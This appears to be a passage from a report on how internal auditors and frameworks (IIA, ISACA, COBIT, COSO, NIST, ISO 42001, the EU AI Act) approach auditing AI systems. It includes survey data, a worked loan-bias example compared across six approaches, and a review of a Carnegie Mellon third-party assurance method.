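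The IIA's general position, that the level of assurance depends on the auditor's procedures, is a better guide. If auditors check the training records of every lending officer at the bank, they can give reasonable assurance that the officers completed the course, however complex the loan model is. But if they have only the vendor's documents and two interviews, they can give at most limited assurance that the model treats applicants fairly. They could give more assurance with access to the model, good test data and an outside specialist, which the IIA says auditors may need. One label for the whole audit would mislead the board, so the auditors would do better to state the level of assurance for each conclusion.

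### A seat on the AI leadership team

The IIA suggests that organisations set up an AI leadership team to monitor AI projects, with members from data science, security, IT, legal, finance, risk and compliance. It says they should also consider including internal audit. It adds that the organisation should structure internal audit's participation in a way that preserves its independence as a provider of assurance, but does not explain how.

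Gartner also recommends that chief audit executives join AI governance committees where feasible, because they hear about new uses early and have a say in how the organisation adopts AI. In a survey on AI-enabled fraud by the IIA and the audit software company AuditBoard, announced in February 2026, 51 per cent of more than 370 audit leaders said their departments already advised management on AI governance or policy. The full results are in AuditBoard's *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud*.

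In one reasonable arrangement, the auditor attends without a vote, the minutes record the auditor's comments as advice, and a different auditor examines the projects later. Similarly, if auditors help management compile the inventory, someone else should check whether it is complete.

Small departments will struggle to separate the roles. Many public-sector audit departments have three or fewer staff, according to *Topical Requirements Raise the Standard* (Seeuws and Stroebel Powers, 2025). Some audit heads also have second-line jobs. For the *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), the IIA's Internal Audit Foundation worked with the software company Optro to survey 373 heads of internal audit in the United States, Canada and the Caribbean in late 2025. Of these, 34 per cent were also responsible for enterprise risk management and 27 per cent for compliance. The IIA's framework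 gives both functions a part in monitoring AI, so these audit heads would need somebody else to audit that monitoring.

### Why it is not mandatory

The framework is guidance, so an auditor who ignores it breaks no IIA rule. The IIA also issues mandatory Topical Requirements, which set a baseline for assurance work on particular risks. The IIA's *What are Topical Requirements?* explains that auditors must apply one when its topic is the subject of an assurance engagement or when the risk comes up during one. They must document whether each item applies and give reasons for leaving any out, and outside quality assessors check those records. Topical Requirements are only recommended for advisory work.

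The IIA has developed Topical Requirements for cybersecurity, third-party relationships and organisational behaviour, but not for AI. Seeuws and Stroebel Powers, who work on standards and professional practice at the IIA, explained in its magazine in December 2025 that cybersecurity and vendor management have well-established practices, whereas people do not yet agree on how organisations should govern and control AI. They consider guidance and educational material more appropriate for now.

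That is a fair reason not to mandate a particular test for bias, but a weaker reason not to mandate the basics. A Topical Requirement covers governance, risk management and control processes, and does not have to set a threshold for any model. A mandatory baseline could start with assigning responsibility for AI and assessing its risks, which NIST, ISO and the IIA already agree an organisation should do. Auditors would have 12 months after the IIA issued the requirement before it took effect.

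Some AI audits already come under the existing Topical Requirements. If a bank buys its loan model from a vendor and the auditors find that the vendor relationship or data security is a significant risk, they must consider the Topical Requirement for that risk, but they have no equivalent duty for the model's fairness.

By August 2026 the IIA had added four members-only questionnaires to support the framework. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) described them as a recent addition, and the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* gives their purposes.

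| Questionnaire | User | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit AI coverage | Audit committee | To assess whether the internal audit plan covers AI appropriately |
| Management AI risk assessment | Enterprise risk management | To assess how well management identifies, evaluates, manages and monitors AI risks |
| Board AI governance | Internal auditors | To assess the board's oversight of AI |
| Management AI risk and control | Internal auditors | To understand how management handles and reports AI risks |

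The audit committee's questionnaire may matter most in practice, because auditors can ignore a voluntary framework more easily than a committee that asks why AI is missing from the audit plan.

### How many auditors examine AI

Internal auditors are putting more effort into AI, Cohn (2026) reported in September in *Internal audit shifts toward high-risk areas like AI*. There is little evidence on how many of them audit it. Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77 per cent of audit functions include AI assessments in their plans. Loupe is a principal at the accounting and advisory firm BDO, according to the biography in *AI to IA*. The article's summary doesn't describe the sample or name a sponsor, so the figure is a rough indication at best, and a planned assessment may never take place.

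The Internal Audit Foundation asked 373 audit heads how they would divide their audit plans for the next 12 months. On average, they allotted 9 per cent to cybersecurity and 8 per cent to other IT work. AI had no category of its own, so any AI audits were counted under other categories. Insufficient funding may limit such audits, since 30 per cent of the audit heads reported it, up from 22 per cent a year earlier.

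Some of the highest percentages in circulation measure how many audit departments use AI, not how many audit it. Gartner (2026) polled 161 audit chiefs during a webinar in May 2026, and 93 per cent said their departments used AI. A department can use AI to summarise its reports every day without ever examining the company's loan model.

Auditors' confidence in this work is low. Gartner reports that 83 per cent of audit leaders called AI governance a priority for 2026, but only 34 per cent felt confident they could address it. In a 2025 survey by AuditBoard (now Optro), the basis of its *Focus on the Future 2026*, 28 per cent of audit leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks, according to Security Informed (2025). Optro sells software to audit departments and was also a partner in the surveys on fraud and audit plans, so the three surveys are less independent than they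 appear.

Most organisations have an AI policy, but far fewer test whether it works, according to *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026). Figures on policies are easier to find than figures on testing, and they vary with who is surveyed. In a 2026 poll of more than 3,400 professionals in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy, ISACA (2026) found that 38 per cent of organisations had a formal AI policy, up from 28 per cent the year before, and 25 per cent had no active policy. Schellman, which sells compliance assessments, surveyed 525 US professionals who work on AI in their organisations. Of these, 57 per cent reported a formal AI governance policy and 44 per cent had procedures for AI incidents, according to *Schellman finds AI governance gap amid regulatory pressure* (Mitchell, 2026). Schellman's policy figure is probably higher because organisations with staff assigned to AI are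 more likely to have written one.

O'Bannon (2026) reports in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* that 74 per cent of Schellman's respondents thought they could pass an AI compliance audit, while 27 per cent called their governance programmes fully mature. Both figures are self-assessments, and a programme can pass an audit without being fully mature, so the lower figure does not necessarily show how many are really ready, though the article's headline treats it that way. Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), a smaller survey conducted with the software company konaAI, similarly found that about 25 per cent of 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders had a strong governance framework.

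A 2026 survey by Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals and 367 institutional investors, according to Compare the Cloud's *A Quarter of Finance Executives Have Watched AI Errors Reach Their Boards*. Among the executives, 84 per cent were somewhat or very confident in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report, even without human review. Yet 26 per cent said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company, as reported in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*. The true share may be higher, because companies whose auditors never looked for such errors would have none to report.

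## Detailed controls from ISACA and COSO, and a worked comparison, 2025 and 2026

Auditors who use the IIA's revised framework have to design most of their own tests. ISACA and COSO cover individual controls in more detail. ISACA offers auditors a workbook, a credential and updated professional standards, and COSO has described the controls it expects for generative AI.

### ISACA's toolkit

ISACA's Artificial Intelligence Audit Toolkit is a spreadsheet of controls. According to ISACA's *A Toolkit to Facilitate AI Governance*, the controls combine two established security texts, NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001, with AI-specific sources. These include the EU AI Act, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and a list of ten machine-learning security risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. ISACA also links the controls to six aspects of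 an explainable decision, taken from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The six aspects are rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

An entry gives the auditor a question, a method for assessing the answer and a list of evidence to request. With an entry on bias, for instance, an auditor at a bank might proceed like this:

1. Ask how the bank tests its loan model for bias, and how often.
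2. Request the evidence, such as test reports and the minutes of the meeting that approved the model.
3. Judge whether the control, as designed, could detect a biased model.
4. Check a sample of the tests to see whether staff ran them and acted on the results.

Management can use the same entry. It shows staff who run the model which records to keep, and the risk department can refer to it when writing policy.

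*AI ガバナンスに関する情報提供* (渡部, 妻川 and 今本, 2025), a set of notes on AI governance for members, includes a review of the toolkit by the standards committee of ISACA's Tokyo chapter. The reviewers liked the concrete lists of evidence and the mapping to NIST's AI framework and the EU AI Act. But the toolkit has so many items that choosing the relevant ones takes considerable time, and some of the questions are abstract. It also assumes that the organisation develops and manages the whole AI system, so it may not suit a company that connects its software to an outside AI service. It has no pass or fail criteria, so each organisation has to define its own.

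### Governing AI with COBIT

ISACA's white paper *Leveraging COBIT for Effective AI System Governance* (2025) is more about management than auditing. It applies COBIT's five domains across the life of an AI system, from the board's decision to build it, through planning, deployment and daily operation, to monitoring. It also matches the qualities of trustworthy AI to COBIT objectives. For example, it matches security to the objectives for managing security services and assets, and resilience to the objective for managing IT changes.

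ISACA illustrates the method with an online retailer that plans an AI customer service system. The retailer starts from what its customers and managers want, turns that into goals for the business and then for IT, and picks the COBIT objectives that serve them. Practice BAI03.06 leads to a process for testing whether the system's answers are accurate and free from bias. MEA04.06 leads to regular audits of the training data, and EDM05.01 leads to a board-level steering committee. The example shows a manager where each task belongs, but it doesn't specify a test for bias or an acceptable error rate.

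The Tokyo chapter praised the retail example and the paper's list of AI risks, but found COBIT abstract in places as guidance on AI because it is built for information technology in general. The chapter wanted more concrete advice and cases for each phase. ISACA concedes that fitting bias and ethical risks into COBIT can be complex and may take significant customisation. An organisation that already uses COBIT has good reason to extend it to AI, but one that doesn't would probably get to a bias test faster through NIST's Playbook.

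### A credential and professional standards

ISACA launched its Advanced in AI Audit credential in 2025. It certifies individuals and does not show whether a company or model meets a standard. Holders of the CISA, ISACA's main qualification for IT auditors, can apply. The IIA's Certified Internal Auditors and several kinds of accountant can also apply if they work in IT audit or advice.

Candidates answer 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours. ISACA's 2025 candidate guide allots 46 per cent of the exam to AI operations, 33 per cent to governance and risk, and 21 per cent to audit tools and techniques. The tasks on which the exam is based include evaluating whether algorithms and models fit the organisation's objectives and policies. This goes further than ISACA's 2018 advice, which left algorithms to specialists. Because the exam is multiple-choice, it can test an auditor's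 knowledge of bias tests but not their ability to run one.

ISACA released the fifth edition of its IT Audit Framework in February 2026, the first update since 2020. The framework covers how IT auditors plan, perform and report their work. The new edition adds guidance on auditing AI and machine learning, and raises expectations for the oversight of automated systems. ISACA also updated a companion guideline on choosing audit samples. The framework is the most binding of ISACA's texts because, according to ISACA's *ITAF Updates Reflect Evolving Emerging Technology Landscape*, CISA holders must follow it. That duty falls on the auditor, so a bank that runs an untested model breaks no ISACA rule.

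### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Later the same month, COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), by Scott Emett of Arizona State University and four co-authors. The paper is guidance on applying COSO's 2013 internal control framework. It keeps the framework's five components and 17 principles and adds practices for generative AI under each.

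- **Control environment.** Each system has a named owner, and the board receives reports on how the organisation uses AI.
- **Risk assessment.** Management asks whether generative AI is the right tool at all, since simpler software may be more reliable, and reassesses the risks whenever the model, data or prompts change.
- **Control activities.** Staff can't change prompts and thresholds without approval, and the people who configure a system don't approve its output.
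- **Information and communication.** The organisation keeps the prompts, outputs, sources and model versions that a reviewer would need.
- **Monitoring.** Staff track errors and decide in advance what will trigger retraining or a return to the previous version.

The guidance then sorts uses of AI into eight types by what the system does, because product names change too quickly. It gives each type its own risks, controls and suggested measures.

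| Capability | Example | A suggested measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Pulling details from customer emails | Accuracy for each field |
| Data transformation | Standardising product categories | Error rate |
| Transactions and reconciliation | Matching invoices to purchase orders | Share of automatic postings within tolerance |
| Workflow | An agent that assigns follow-up tasks | How often staff override it |
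| Judgement and forecasting | Predicting customer demand | Average forecast error |
| Monitoring | Scanning sensor data for faults | False alarms and missed cases |
| Retrieval and summary | Condensing a new regulation | Share of summaries that reviewers correct |
| Work alongside people | Writing code that a programmer reviews | Number of data leaks |

Emett and colleagues tell organisations to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation, because generative AI can produce wrong answers that sound confident. The amount of checking should match the risk. Staff can redo the AI's work, review a sample of it, test the system on cases with known answers, watch its output for unusual patterns, compare several models or bring in an outside reviewer. Comparing models takes little effort, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

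Under the more exact rule for financial reporting, management relies on AI when it uses the output as part of the evidence that a control works. For example, if AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents and a manager approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output, management is relying on AI even though a person approved the posting. If the control's owner repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample, and documents the review, management is not relying on the AI. When management does rely on AI, it must document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence for an auditor. The rule is useful because "a human reviews it" is easy to write in a control description but often means little.

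The guidance also describes an agent that posts reconciliations automatically, but only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy. With a threshold of 0.95, for instance, the agent would post a match it scored at 0.97 and send one at 0.91 to a person, with enough context to decide. Several people must approve any change to the threshold. After a change, staff sample the new postings for accuracy and monitor the model's behaviour. These controls matter because someone with a month-end backlog will be tempted to lower the threshold. The organisation also has to check that matches scored at 0.95 are right about 95% of the time, because otherwise the threshold won't reliably limit errors.

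COSO leaves the organisation to set the threshold. Emett and colleagues expect organisations to move from single pass-or-fail measures to tolerance ranges for accuracy, bias, security and other qualities, but they don't give figures either.

### One loan system under six approaches

In this invented example, a bank in the EU builds a system that uses a language model to read and score loan applications. The bank tests it on 1,000 applications from each of two groups. The system approves 600 (60 per cent) from the first group and 450 (45 per cent) from the second, so the second group's approval rate is 0.75 times the first's.

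The ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system is unfair. Applicants in the second group may have lower incomes or more debt. The model may also be responding to a writing style that correlates with group membership. The bank could compare applicants with similar finances, or submit an application twice, changing only the details that reveal the group. It should repeat each submission, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. Past loans are of limited help because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

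The auditor also needs enough cases. With 25 applications from each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 14 percentage points, so a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 from each, the standard error would be about 2 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the same gap.

None of the six approaches sets a numerical pass mark for the ratio. US hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but none of the six adopts that figure for loans.

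| Approach | Who examines the system | Criteria | Evidence | What follows from the gap | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | The bank's internal auditors | The bank's policies, the law and the IIA's baseline | AI inventory, interviews, test records, ideally the auditors' own tests | A finding if the gap exceeds the bank's limit, or if the bank has no limit | Internal audit report |
| ISACA | IT auditors, from inside or outside the bank | Toolkit controls on bias, with pass criteria that the bank defines | Bias tests, data checks, records of changes | A conclusion on whether the controls caught the gap and staff acted on it | Completed workbook and audit report |
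| COSO | Management, then internal or external auditors | The 17 principles and the bank's tolerances | Prompts, model versions, logs, test results by group | If the outcome is biased, management treats it as a deficiency, finds the cause and corrects it | Deficiency assessment and remediation log |
| NIST | The bank's staff, or reviewers it invites | The framework's outcomes, especially Measure 2.11, and the bank's risk tolerance | Fairness metrics, error rates, a search for stand-in variables | The bank decides whether to reduce, accept or avoid the risk | Internal risk record |
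| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body's auditors | Clauses 4 to 10 and the controls the bank chose | Documents, interviews, sampled records | A nonconformity if the bank ignored its own criteria; the gap alone does not prevent certification | Audit report, and a certificate if the bank passes |
| EU AI Act | The bank, as provider; authorities may check | Articles 9 to 15 and 17, with thresholds the bank sets in advance | Technical file, test results, data records | The bank must correct any failure to meet the requirements before it signs | EU declaration of conformity |

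The findings depend largely on the bank's own limit. If its policy requires a ratio of at least 0.80, internal auditors would report a breach, and an auditor using ISACA's toolkit would ask why the system had passed testing. An ISO certifier would raise a nonconformity if staff had seen the result and done nothing. If the bank had also set 0.80 as a threshold under the AI Act, it couldn't properly sign the declaration.

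With a limit of 0.70, the same system would meet the bank's policy. Auditors could still challenge the limit, and an authority would not have to accept it. If the bank had no limit, its internal auditors should report that first. The AI Act is the only one of the six that puts a legal duty on the bank. It would require thresholds, but does not specify that one must be for an approval ratio. The bank could postpone that duty by putting the system into use before December 2027.

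Under COSO's guidance, the bank would also have to justify using a language model when a conventional scoring model might be more reliable and easier to explain. The rule on reliance would apply only if the bank used the scores in a financial reporting control, for example when estimating loan losses.

### Process and behaviour

A bank could hold an ISO certificate and a favourable audit report on its controls while the ratio stayed at 0.75. Critics object that such frameworks examine how an organisation works more than how its AI behaves. This objection applies most strongly to ISO certification and COBIT-based audits. It is weaker against NIST's framework and the AI Act, which both call for tests of the system itself, although the organisation usually runs them.

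Auditors also have good reason to examine process, because a test shows only how a system behaved on one day with one set of data. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team uses AI to find termination clauses in contracts. The tool is accurate on clean files but much worse on scanned faxes, so the team has people check the doubtful ones. Later, a vendor's update makes the tool less accurate. Quarterly monitoring catches the problem, which a single test before launch could not have done, and the team restores the old version within 24 hours.

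Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, proposed a method that covers both. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, released the paper in January 2026. It uses "assurance" more broadly than auditors do, to include continuing advice on how to improve a system. The paper sets five requirements for such a method:

1. It examines both the process and the outcomes.
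2. It covers every stage of a system's life and everyone involved, including the people it affects.
3. It gives assessors clear instructions.
4. It produces concrete recommendations.
5. It has evidence that it is usable and effective.

In the team's prototype, outside assessors identify who is responsible for each stage, interview those people, and collect data, code and models. They then grade process and outcomes separately on a four-level scale, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and give the whole system one of four overall ratings. They give the lowest rating when they did not get enough access to judge the system. This is sensible, because a report based on poor access can otherwise look like a clean one.

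The researchers tried the method on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. They interviewed four employees and learned that the firm had pushed ahead partly to show it was doing something with AI, without properly consulting the intended users. The second was a tool that a public agency was still testing for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed seven people there, including a user who wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

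These are real problems, and a test of either model alone would probably have missed them. But the researchers collected no information on outcomes in either trial, such as the data used or the models' recorded performance, so they tried only half of what the first requirement calls for, the half that existing frameworks already cover best. They also used the first system to develop the grading scale, so that trial was not an independent test. They interviewed nobody from the communities that the housing tool would affect.

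Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance gave their views on the method after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it comprehensive and thought experienced professionals could learn it easily. One called it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and none had used the method. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work.

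The trials support the modest conclusion that structured interviews can uncover organisational problems across a system's life. They do not show that the method can detect harmful behaviour or that organisations improve after using it. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and propose longer studies that give assessors access to outcomes and compare teams that use the method with teams that don't.
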